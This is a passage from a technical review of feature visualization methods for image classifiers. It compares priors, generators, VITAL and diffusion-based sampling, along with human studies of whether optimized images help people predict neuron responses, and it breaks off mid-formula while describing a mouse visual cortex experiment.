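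They tested how much they could disturb a layer's activations before the image became unrecoverable. They added random noise to the activations for 64 ImageNet photographs and inverted the result, measuring the changes by correlation distance (one minus the correlation). In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, activations at a distance of 0.7 from the originals still gave images within 0.1 of the original photographs. The result also held without the deep image prior, so the recovered detail came from the activations, not the generator.

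## How do the published methods compare?

Baust and colleagues divide priors into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit prior adds a penalty to the objective, as in a(x) − λR(x). An implicit prior changes the search space, or the measure of distance in it, without changing the objective. They class total variation, image blurring and the bilateral filter as explicit, though the bilateral filter only by analogy with a form of heat flow that slows down at edges. The implicit priors include update blurring, Sobolev filtering of the gradient, multiscale image representations, and trained or untrained generators.

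The implicit priors work in two different ways. Some rule out most images. MACO, for example, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its ImageNet average. Update blurring, Fourier coordinates and large untrained generators allow nearly every image and only change which ones the search finds first, so the result depends on when the search stops.

Other methods fit neither group. Jitter, which Baust and colleagues leave out, changes the activation term itself, so the search maximizes the average activation over shifted copies of the image. Starting from a mean image affects only which local maximum the search reaches. Baust and colleagues also point out that any regularization used in training a network affects the images later made from it. They leave this for future work, but the clear images from adversarially trained networks are an example.

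The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues sorts the methods by the defect they address. Blurring, total variation, jitter, bilateral filters and realistic colour patches improve local statistics, such as noise and colour. Only a few methods, such as enlarging the image in stages, center bias and mean-image starts, target global structure. A third group targets diversity. This scheme is more useful than the explicit and implicit division for predicting what an image will look like, but less useful for predicting what happens if the search runs longer.

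### Earlier methods on the same classes

In a figure in their paper on multifaceted visualization, Nguyen and colleagues show the results of earlier methods and their own on the same classes. They chose the classes for which earlier papers had published images, so they could not pick classes that suited their own methods.

They found unnatural colours and repeated fragments in the 2013 images made with an L2 penalty, including several ostrich heads without bodies. The 2015 images made with Gaussian blur had the same faults and were also too blurry. Wei and colleagues' patch prior still produced duplicated lighthouses for "beacon". The paper's introduction lists these images among those with unnatural colours, but its supplement does not.

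Nguyen and colleagues judged total variation better than the other three methods, but it did not fix the problems with colour or repetition. Their own two methods did better, with center bias reducing repetition and starting from a mean image improving colour and global structure.

The figure is useful for differences as large as these, but it is weaker evidence about close cases because the people who invented two of the methods also judged the results, and they say the judgement is subjective. The older images came from papers that each used their own settings, and the figure does not show how strongly each image excites its unit.

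Better images also changed what the researchers concluded about the networks. After their fooling images of 2014, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that classifiers learn a few distinctive features of each class and ignore its global structure. In 2016 they took their more coherent images as evidence that classifiers do learn the structure and surroundings of objects. That conclusion is justified only if the structure comes from the classifier rather than the prior. This problem is more serious when the prior was trained on photographs.

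### Trained generators

Later in 2016, Nguyen and colleagues replaced hand-designed priors with a trained image generator G. It takes a code y of 4,096 numbers and returns a picture. The search looks for

ŷ = arg max_y [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ],

with λ = 0.005. The generator's weights stay fixed and its input changes, the reverse of the deep image prior.

The generator had been trained to reconstruct photographs from their fc6 activations in an AlexNet variant. It was trained to match each photograph's pixels and its activations in a comparison network, and to fool a discriminator, a network trained alongside it to tell generated pictures from real ones. During the search, Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within the range it usually takes for real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

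The results looked almost real, but they depended on which layer the code came from. Generators trained on codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those trained on codes from fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code describes one small region, so the search has to adjust the regions separately, with no information about whether the picture contains one robin or four. Each number in fc6, a fully connected layer, draws on the entire picture. Convolutional codes may also be harder to optimize because they contain many more numbers.

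This trained generator restricts the search far more than an untrained one, which can eventually reproduce static. It has only 4,096 adjustable inputs, and training has tuned its outputs to resemble photographs. In the 2019 survey's version of the side-by-side figure, Nguyen and colleagues judge its colours and global structure the most realistic of seven methods, but the figure does not include the deep image prior.

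The restriction has drawbacks. According to the survey, the pictures for a unit vary little and resemble the nine validation photographs that activate it most. A later version added noise at each step and a learned prior on the code to increase variety.

The generator also works best on networks like the one it learned from. It gave good pictures for a network with AlexNet's design that classified scenes instead of objects. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator may not suit these designs, or that the gradient deteriorates in deeper networks. Better pictures do not mean that a network has learned more about what objects look like, because GoogLeNet and the ResNet both classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than the AlexNet variant. The correct class is among the top five choices 88.9% of the time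 for GoogLeNet, 93.3% for the ResNet and 79.9% for the AlexNet variant.

### Does the generator supply the detail?

A generator trained on photographs might draw whole objects in natural colours whatever the unit responds to. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered copies of the same photographs. They made the copies for one classifier by cutting each photograph into quarters and rearranging the quarters at random, for another by swapping the colour channels, and for the third by blurring the photographs.

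They then visualized all three classifiers with the original generator. According to the paper's supplement, the units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out textures, while the units for ordinary classes mostly produced ordinary pictures. The generator had not been trained on altered photographs, so these differences must come from the classifiers. This is good evidence that a picture's arrangement, colours and sharpness depend on the unit, at least when the differences are this large.

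A second experiment in the supplement gave a more ambiguous result. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on only 10% and 25% of the ImageNet photographs. These networks classified 20.2% and 31.5% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on the full training set. The pictures generated for them were worse, as one would expect if the classifier matters, but still recognizable. Either the weaker classifiers had learned roughly what the objects look like, or the generator filled in what they had not learned.

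Nguyen and colleagues also searched for the training photographs closest to their synthetic pictures, comparing pixels and the activations of eight layers, and found no sign that the generator had copied any. They did not test finer details. If a unit responds to fur in general, the picture may show whichever kind of fur the generator produces most easily. The method also cannot reveal a response to something the generator cannot produce, such as the static that strongly excites standard networks. They found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit.

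### Matching the features of real photographs

Besides using a different prior, *VITAL* matches the features of about 50 reference photographs instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class; for a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

The comparison works on one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has P positions. Sort its values for the synthetic image from smallest to largest, and call them z₍₁₎, …, z₍P₎. Do the same for each reference photograph and average the sorted lists to get r₍₁₎, …, r₍P₎. The loss is

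(1/P) Σ_i (z₍i₎ − r₍i₎)²,

which the method adds up over channels and several layers. For example, if a channel has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the sorted reference values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the loss pulls 0.2 towards 0.1, 0.4 towards 0.3 and 0.9 towards 0.6.

This discourages repetition directly. If a channel for shiny green skin is active over a tenth of a typical pepper photograph, a picture covered in skin has too many high values in that channel. But the loss ignores where the values occur, which may be why the method has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer report unrealistic structure in a Persian cat and a husky, and pictures of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner that people found hard to interpret.

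Görgün and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate the relevance weights for hidden units. Without these weights, grass that often appears behind an animal would also appear in the visualization of a unit that detects only the animal's ear.

The VITAL paper compares its method with MACO, the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, and DeepInversion, which maximizes a class score while also matching statistics of the network's features. The table gives the results for the class units of a ResNet-50. CLIP was used to classify each picture, and a lower FID is better.

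| Method | Pictures that ResNet-50 assigns to the right class | Pictures that CLIP assigns to the right class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |

CLIP recognized 69.1% of real photographs in the same test. VITAL also had by far the best CLIP scores, between 56.0% and 68.2%, on a DenseNet, a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. MACO scored no higher than 17.5% on any of the five networks.

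These measures give higher scores to pictures that resemble photographs of the class, which the method receives as input. A program that ignored the unit and returned a random training photograph of the class would also score well on all three. On one of the vision transformers, CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures slightly more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%), so a high score can mean only that a picture is a clear example of its class.

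The scores of the competing methods also depend heavily on settings. When Görgün and colleagues raised MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the share of its pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. They nevertheless found the larger pictures easier to read. DeepInversion optimizes pictures in batches, and when they reduced the batch from 64 pictures to one, its CLIP score fell from 29.9% to 4.7%.

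A test on 90 hidden units is closer to the purpose of activation maximization. For each unit, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from synthetic pictures with those from the 50 photographs that excited it most. They reported the probability that a random synthetic picture excites the unit more than a random one of those photographs, calculated as an area under a curve. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The 50 best photographs are a demanding standard, but it is striking that the Fourier method and MACO, which are designed to maximize activation, usually produced pictures that excited the units less than the photographs did.

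*VITAL* also includes a study with 58 volunteers in three parts:

- Participants saw a class name and rated how well each method's picture showed it, from 1 to 5.
- They saw photographs that excited a hidden unit and rated how well the pictures from VITAL and MACO matched them.
- They described a picture in their own words, without knowing the class, and a text-comparison program measured how close each description was to the class name.

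VITAL did best in all three parts. It had an advantage in the second, because it builds its pictures to match photographs of this kind. The third is the strongest test, since participants had no label or photograph to guide them. VITAL's median similarity there was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. This shows that people could tell which class a picture represented, but it doesn't show which features of the class the network uses.

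In a smaller study, 42 people used the pictures to predict how units would respond. For hidden units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. For class units, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%. The study covered only four class units and nine hidden ones, and it is hard to distinguish the methods when scores are so close to the maximum.

### Sampling many images instead of finding one

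Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to hand-designed priors on principle. The image that maximizes a(x) − λR(x) is the peak of a distribution proportional to

exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor is a proxy for the probability of x among natural images. Using a total variation penalty therefore means assuming that flat patches are common in photographs, so a viewer cannot tell whether flat patches in the result come from the unit or from that assumption.

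They also argue that the peak of a distribution can be a poor example of it, even when the prior is right. For example, in static where each of 154,587 pixel values varies independently around grey, following a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the most probable image is plain grey. Yet nearly every sample looks like static and lies at a distance of about √154,587, or 393, from plain grey. An optimizer therefore returns an image that resembles none of the samples.

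Zhou and colleagues therefore want a distribution q of images instead of one image. If p is the distribution of natural images, q should stay as close to p as possible while its average activation reaches a chosen level m:

minimize KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], subject to E_q[a(x)] ≥ m.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they differ. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives log(q/p) = βa(x) plus a constant, so

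q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x)),

where β depends on m. Suppose there are three kinds of image with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and activations of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 2, their probabilities become about 43%, 32% and 26%. Simple maximization would show only the third kind.

The idea has a predecessor. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes activation maximization as sampling from the product of an image prior and a classifier, with the update

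x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + noise.

Without the noise, the search climbs towards a peak. With it, the search can wander among many probable images.

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model for p, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, their method EnergyDPS estimates the finished picture, computes the gradient of the unit's activation at that estimate, and moves the picture slightly in that direction. The method only approximates sampling from q, because exact sampling would need a correction term that they cannot compute. A diffusion model is hard to place in Baust and colleagues' scheme because it supplies the gradient of log p(x), as an explicit penalty would, but without a written formula for the penalty.

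One study compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features of a sparse autoencoder variant trained on a convolutional DINOv3 network. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce pictures that strongly activate a feature. The study adjusted all three methods to reach similar activations, a control that the 2016 figure lacked. Four people and two AI models then saw sets of four pictures without knowing which method had produced them, described what the pictures had in common, and rated how clear the shared content was from 1 to 4.

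| Method | Average from four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Variance of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.251 |

The human raters' averages come from the individual scores in the paper's appendix. Its main table lists 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which average only the first three raters' scores. EnergyDPS has the highest average either way, but the order of the other two changes. The raters also disagreed about the size of the lead. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57.

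The last column shows how much the raters' descriptions differed, and the gap between EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer is small. Agreement between raters also doesn't show that their descriptions were right, which the study could not check because the features have no known labels.

EnergyDPS also scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality, but one of the paper's tests casts doubt on what such measures show. Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. On one measure the score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42. A model that can draw only faces is unlikely to represent 100 arbitrary features well, so the measure must depend largely on how polished the pictures look.

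Zhou and colleagues also gave EnergyDPS a second goal, matching a description of a great white shark. As they increased its weight, the subject of the pictures changed while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. The same happened when they pulled the pictures towards an arbitrary reference image. A high activation therefore does not show that the unit determined what is in the picture. Zhou and colleagues use this as an argument against outside objectives, but a learned prior can have the same effect. They accept that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

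Sampling can still show something that maximization misses. At moderate activations, images for one feature showed green courts with line markings, often without a clear ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Ordinary maximization would probably have shown the ball but not the court.

On the same graphics processor, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture, MACO 48 and DiffExplainer 217. Searching ImageNet for the photographs that most strongly activate one feature took 4,252 seconds, although a single pass through the photographs could find them for every feature.

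### The methods side by side

No common test covers all these methods. Zhou and colleagues did not include VITAL, and neither of the two recent studies includes Gaussian blur, mean-image starts or the deep image prior. The table below therefore lists each method's requirements and supporting evidence instead of ranking the methods. The compute estimates are rough and relative to a plain search, and the times come from different studies and machines.

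| Method | What it constrains | Images or training data needed | Images per unit | Relative cost | Networks tested | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | extreme pixel values | none | one | low | one ImageNet network | inspection |
| Image blurring | fine detail in the image | none | one | low | AlexNet copy, GoogLeNet, VGG networks, robot controllers | inspection |
| Update blurring | fine detail in each step | none | one | low | VGG19 | inspection |
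| Sobolev filters | fine detail, less strongly | none | one | low | VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | inspection, inversion test |
| Total variation | sum of slopes in the image | none | one | low to medium | AlexNet variant, VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | inspection, inversion tests |
| Bilateral filter | fine detail away from edges | none | one | low to medium | GoogLeNet, brain-scan networks | inspection |
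| Fourier coordinates with random transformations | growth of each wave, sensitivity to small changes | average statistics of photographs | one, or several with a diversity term | medium | GoogLeNet, later ResNets and transformers | inspection, metrics, user studies |
| MACO | strength of every wave | average spectrum of photographs | one | medium (23–48 seconds) | VGG16, ResNets, transformers | metrics, user study |
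| Masked pathways with patch prior | neurons in use, colours of patches | class photographs, patch database | two or three | medium | AlexNet | inspection |
| Mean-image starts | starting image | photographs that excite the unit | ten | medium, plus clustering | AlexNet variant | inspection |
| Center bias | where new objects can form | none | one | medium | AlexNet variant | inspection |
| Deep image prior | which patterns form first | none | one | high (several minutes) | AlexNet, VGG-16 | inspection |
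| Trained generator | range of possible pictures | about 1.3 million photographs to train it | several, but similar | medium, after costly training | AlexNet variants, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 | inspection, altered-class tests |
| VITAL | distribution of features | about 50 photographs per unit | one per reference set | medium (40 seconds) to high (2–3 minutes for hidden units) | ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt, two transformers | metrics, two user studies |
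| EnergyDPS | probability under a diffusion model | a trained diffusion model | as many as wanted | high (96 seconds) | one DINOv3 network | metrics, small blinded study |

The evidence for activation maximization methods that need no photographs comes almost entirely from inspecting their pictures, mostly with older networks. Every method with a user study uses information from photographs, ranging from an average spectrum (MACO) to 50 examples per unit (VITAL). The published comparisons therefore cannot show whether people find the newer pictures clearer because the pictures describe the units better or because they contain more information from photographs.

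## Do the images tell people what a neuron responds to?

An optimized image can be easy to recognize and still mislead people about what a unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) imagine a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. One of its units responds only to grass, but the optimized image for that unit shows a lifelike cow in a field. Most people who saw it would conclude that the unit detects cows. Conversely, an unconstrained search produces static that excites a unit strongly, but viewers can learn nothing from it.

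One way to test an image is to ask whether people who have seen it can predict what the unit does with new photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

The second term matters because people can sometimes guess fairly well without any help.

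### Is the prior already an interpretation?

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argues that before anyone looks at the picture, researchers have already interpreted the network twice, by reducing a very high-dimensional space to something people can see and by choosing a regularizer. A unit need not encode any human concept, but a prior based on natural images makes the search represent whatever it encodes in familiar terms, so a familiar-looking result is partly due to the prior.

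Offert's main example is a 2016 project by Gabriel Goh, who used a trained generator to visualize a Yahoo classifier for detecting pornography. The images that the classifier rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. "Not pornography" has no appearance of its own, and Goh concluded that the training set had probably included landscapes as negative examples. For Offert, this shows how a human choice about what represents a concept gets into a model. But if Goh was right, the images also revealed something true about the training data. We can't confirm this from the images alone, because the generator may just produce landscapes easily.

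Priors are usually defended on the grounds that images made without one are unreadable. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from weak to strong priors. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations, but their images have less to do with how the network behaves in real use. Strong priors give realistic images, but may add things that tend to appear together in photographs. Real photographs are at the strong end of the spectrum, and no point on it is neutral. Only adversarially trained networks partly avoid this problem, because they give readable images without a regularizer.

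Offert's objection therefore applies to nearly every readable image of a standard network, and cannot be used to identify the misleading ones. That requires testing whether the images help people make correct predictions. Offert also recommends showing many images of a unit instead of one.

### Which photograph excites the unit more?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on hidden units. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. As a guide, they had nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The references were either real photographs or optimized images made with the Fourier method from *Feature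 Visualization*.

In a first experiment with ten people, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The optimized images were clearly useful, but people did better with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 people repeated this comparison and found a wider gap, with 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. Borowski and colleagues also showed people a single highly activating reference, which gave 64% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph. More images helped in both cases, as Offert's advice would suggest, but one photograph helped about as much as 18 optimized images.

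People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than laypeople. Channels that Olah and colleagues had chosen as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, though a test with ten people could miss a modest difference.

These scores are close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs in each trial from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Photographs may also have an unfair advantage as references, since the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues respond that researchers mainly want to know how networks treat natural images.

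People can choose the correct test image by matching scenes, without knowing what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, most of the photographs that excite it will show birds, and so will the correct test image. A participant who thinks the unit detects beaks or blue sky will still choose correctly.

### What happens when part of the photograph is hidden?

*Feature Visualization* had argued for using optimized images in this situation because optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again on GoogLeNet and with the same visualization method.

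The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the photograph shows a bird, knowing that birds excite the channel is not enough to choose correctly, because both copies show the same bird.

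The study involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of its five main conditions, and two of the researchers.

| What participants saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |

The optimized images had a utility of about 7 percentage points by the survey's definition. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. The two researchers, who designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

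The optimized images had no advantage on the task that should have suited them best, but the photographs no longer had the lead they showed in the earlier study. Part of that lead may have come from matching scenes. The task may also have been too insensitive to separate the methods, since the square had a fixed size and the two copies sometimes excited the unit almost equally. People tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger.

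*Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends checking whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues computed it for the choices in their 2021 study. No average exceeded 0.40, and people who saw optimized images agreed relatively little with one another. The researchers suggest that people get more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar.

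Fel and colleagues used a variant of this task in the study with 174 people in which MACO beat the Fourier method. In an earlier pilot with 42 people, even those who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. They then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

The main study reports differences in log-odds. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without images, the estimates imply about 66% with the Fourier method and 75% to 79% with MACO, depending on whether the images also had a mask that hid the less important areas. The Fourier gain was not statistically significant, but it is close to the 7-point gain of 2021, so the two studies may have found the same small benefit.

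MACO's gain is larger, but the units were all class scores, such as those for "broccoli" and "llama". A person who recognizes the object already knows most of what such a unit responds to. The result is weaker evidence about hidden units, whose images can be recognizable but misleading. Fel and colleagues also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. This is a reasonable way to remove people who misunderstood the task, but it would also remove anyone the images had consistently misled.

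### Are larger and newer networks easier to understand?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again used the task of choosing between two photographs, this time with nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned pictures. More than 1,900 people took part, and the study covered 767 randomly chosen units.

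Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to predict. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for most networks, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. There were reasons to expect an improvement. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to make one unit respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like those of people.

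Optimized images were less helpful than photographs for every network on which Zimmermann and colleagues tried them, and there were signs that they helped less for more accurate networks. This may be partly because researchers developed the Fourier method on GoogLeNet. The team tried to make the comparison fair by choosing the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. They required the optimized images to excite the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They found no method they considered sound for vision transformers, so they tested those networks only with photographs.

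People predicted neurons' responses from optimized images significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard version, and better than for every other network except GoogLeNet. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that such networks give clearer images, and this is the first evidence from a prediction task that those images are also more informative. Photographs were far more helpful even for this network.

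Two further results concern how much people really understood:

- **Less extreme photographs.** For two ResNet-50 networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and correspondingly weak ones. With optimized images as references, accuracy fell almost to chance. It also fell sharply with photographs.
- **Confidence.** With photographs as references, people were usually right more often when they felt confident. With optimized images, this held for at most two of the networks, so people had little idea when to trust their own reading.

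An activation at the 99th percentile is still strong, so the images seem to show only the very top of a unit's range. A unit also influences the rest of the network at lower activations.

The table summarizes the prediction studies. All of them used the Fourier method, and only the last also tested another kind of optimized image.

| Study | People | Networks | Optimized images | Photographs | No images |
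|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | GoogLeNet | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | GoogLeNet | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 323, plus two researchers | GoogLeNet | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | over 1,900 | nine networks | below photographs throughout | about 80% | not tested |
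| Fel and colleagues | 174 | VGG16, ResNet50, ViT | MACO better than no images, Fourier not significantly | not tested | baseline |

Neither these studies nor the user studies in *VITAL* tested images made with Gaussian blurring alone, with mean-image starts or with an untrained generator, so we can't infer from them how well those methods work. Blurring might make an image less useful because it removes texture, and showing images for different facets might help because together they cover more of what excites a unit.

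The studies also examined one unit at a time, but a network may represent a feature as a combination of many units. *Sparks of Explainability* suggests repeating the MACO experiment with such combinations. If the combinations correspond more closely to single concepts than individual units do, the same visualization method might give people more useful images.

### Does the network process optimized images like photographs?

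Geirhos and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why optimized images help less than photographs. If an optimized image of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate mostly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. They tested this on ten randomly chosen class units of GoogLeNet, with ten optimized images per class made with the Fourier method.

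For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), for pairs from different classes (s_diff), and for pairs of an optimized image and a photograph of its class (s_opt). They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

The similarity is 1 if the optimized image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would. If the three correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the similarity would be 0.1.

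The similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, where an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a pizza or an aeroplane would be. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes, to check whether any unusual picture would fail this test. Except in the last few layers, activations were still much more similar between two photographs of the same kind of object than between an optimized image and a photograph. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although optimized images may differ from ImageNet photographs far more than these datasets do.

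How much this matters depends on the layer. An optimized image could contain the right parts but differ from photographs in early layers because its colours and textures are unnatural. The low similarity in middle layers is a bigger problem, because Olah and colleagues describe some of those layers as responding to parts of objects. The rise in similarity towards the last layer is only partly reassuring, because the search directly maximizes a unit in that layer.

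Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one visualization method. The test also measures how similar the activations are, not which of them caused the final response. Images made with another prior might do better, and researchers could test this without recruiting participants.

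Passing the test would not prove that an image is faithful. The lifelike cow on grass would pass easily, even though the unit responds only to grass. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the test necessary but not sufficient. They recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, which makes the images poor evidence for an outside auditor.

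### What can an optimized image guarantee?

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies whatever the prior, although better priors might bring the images closer to photographs. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the viewer has the exact images with the highest and lowest activations and knows those activations, f_max and f_min, which is more than any real search provides. The viewer may use any rule to predict f(x) for other images x.

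One simple rule is to guess halfway between f_min and f_max every time. Its error is never more than

(f_max − f_min)/2.

The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same best and worst images and the same two activations, but the rule is wrong about f′ by at least this amount on some image. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot even be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

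An example adapted from one of the proofs needs only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂:

- Unit A: 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)
- Unit B: 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, so their visualizations are identical. But when both pixels are white, unit A activates at 0.9 and unit B at only 0.1. The best image contains everything that raises the activation but doesn't show how much each part matters, which is also why a picture of a cow on grass can mislead.

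Showing several images can help here. A search like Cadena and colleagues', for varied images that still reach 90% of the maximum, could find the all-white image for unit A but not for unit B. This would not remove the limit in general because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two units can share the same five or ten peaks and still behave very differently close to them.

The theorems hold for neural networks in general, including those that minimize a training loss, and for several simpler kinds of function. For convex functions, the first result weakens to an unavoidable error of a quarter of the range. A viewer can predict the activation reliably only under strong assumptions, such as the unit being a linear function of a single number. A viewer who knows that the activation changes slowly enough across image space may at least be able to tell whether a given activation is closer to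 the maximum or the minimum.

The theorems are consistent with participants choosing correctly 82% of the time. They cover the worst case over every possible unit and image, whereas the participants judged photographs with extreme activations in one trained network. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training tends to produce units whose best images are good guides to their behaviour. Their argument also applies to explanations that use the photographs that activate a unit most, and those helped people more. The theorems imply that finding the true maximum is not by itself a reason to trust the image.

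Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea that simpler units should be easier to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units from the 2023 human study, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during a search. People predicted units more accurately when the gradient turned less in the first steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and accuracy. But a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02), so the evidence is preliminary.

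## Do images optimized this way excite neurons in the brain?

An optimized image reliably excites its unit in an artificial network, even if it looks like static, because the search measures the unit's activation at every step. A neuron in an animal's brain is a harder test. Researchers cannot run backpropagation through a brain, so they take the gradient from a network that imitates the neuron. An image that works only because of that network's quirks should not excite the real neuron.

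### The experimental loop

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran this test on the primary visual cortex (V1) of five mice. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. The experiment had four steps:

1. Show an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each, and record the responses of over 2,000 neurons with a microscope that detects a fluorescent marker of their activity.
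2. Overnight, train a convolutional network to predict every neuron's response to a photograph.
3. Run activation maximization on the network's output for one neuron.
4. On later days, find the same neuron again and show the mouse the optimized image along with comparison images.

The network had three convolutional layers shared by all neurons, followed by a separate weighted sum for each neuron. It also took into account the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its predictions reached 77.8% of the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings.

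Step 4 can fail even when the model predicts responses to photographs well, because an optimized image is unlike anything in the training set. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* notes that networks trained on natural videos perform poorly on artificial stimuli.

Walker and colleagues started each search from noise and smoothed it in three ways. After every step they blurred the whole image with a Gaussian whose width shrank during the search, as Øygard had done. They also filtered the gradient before adding it, multiplying each wave by a factor proportional to

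(ω_x² + ω_y²)^(−0.1),

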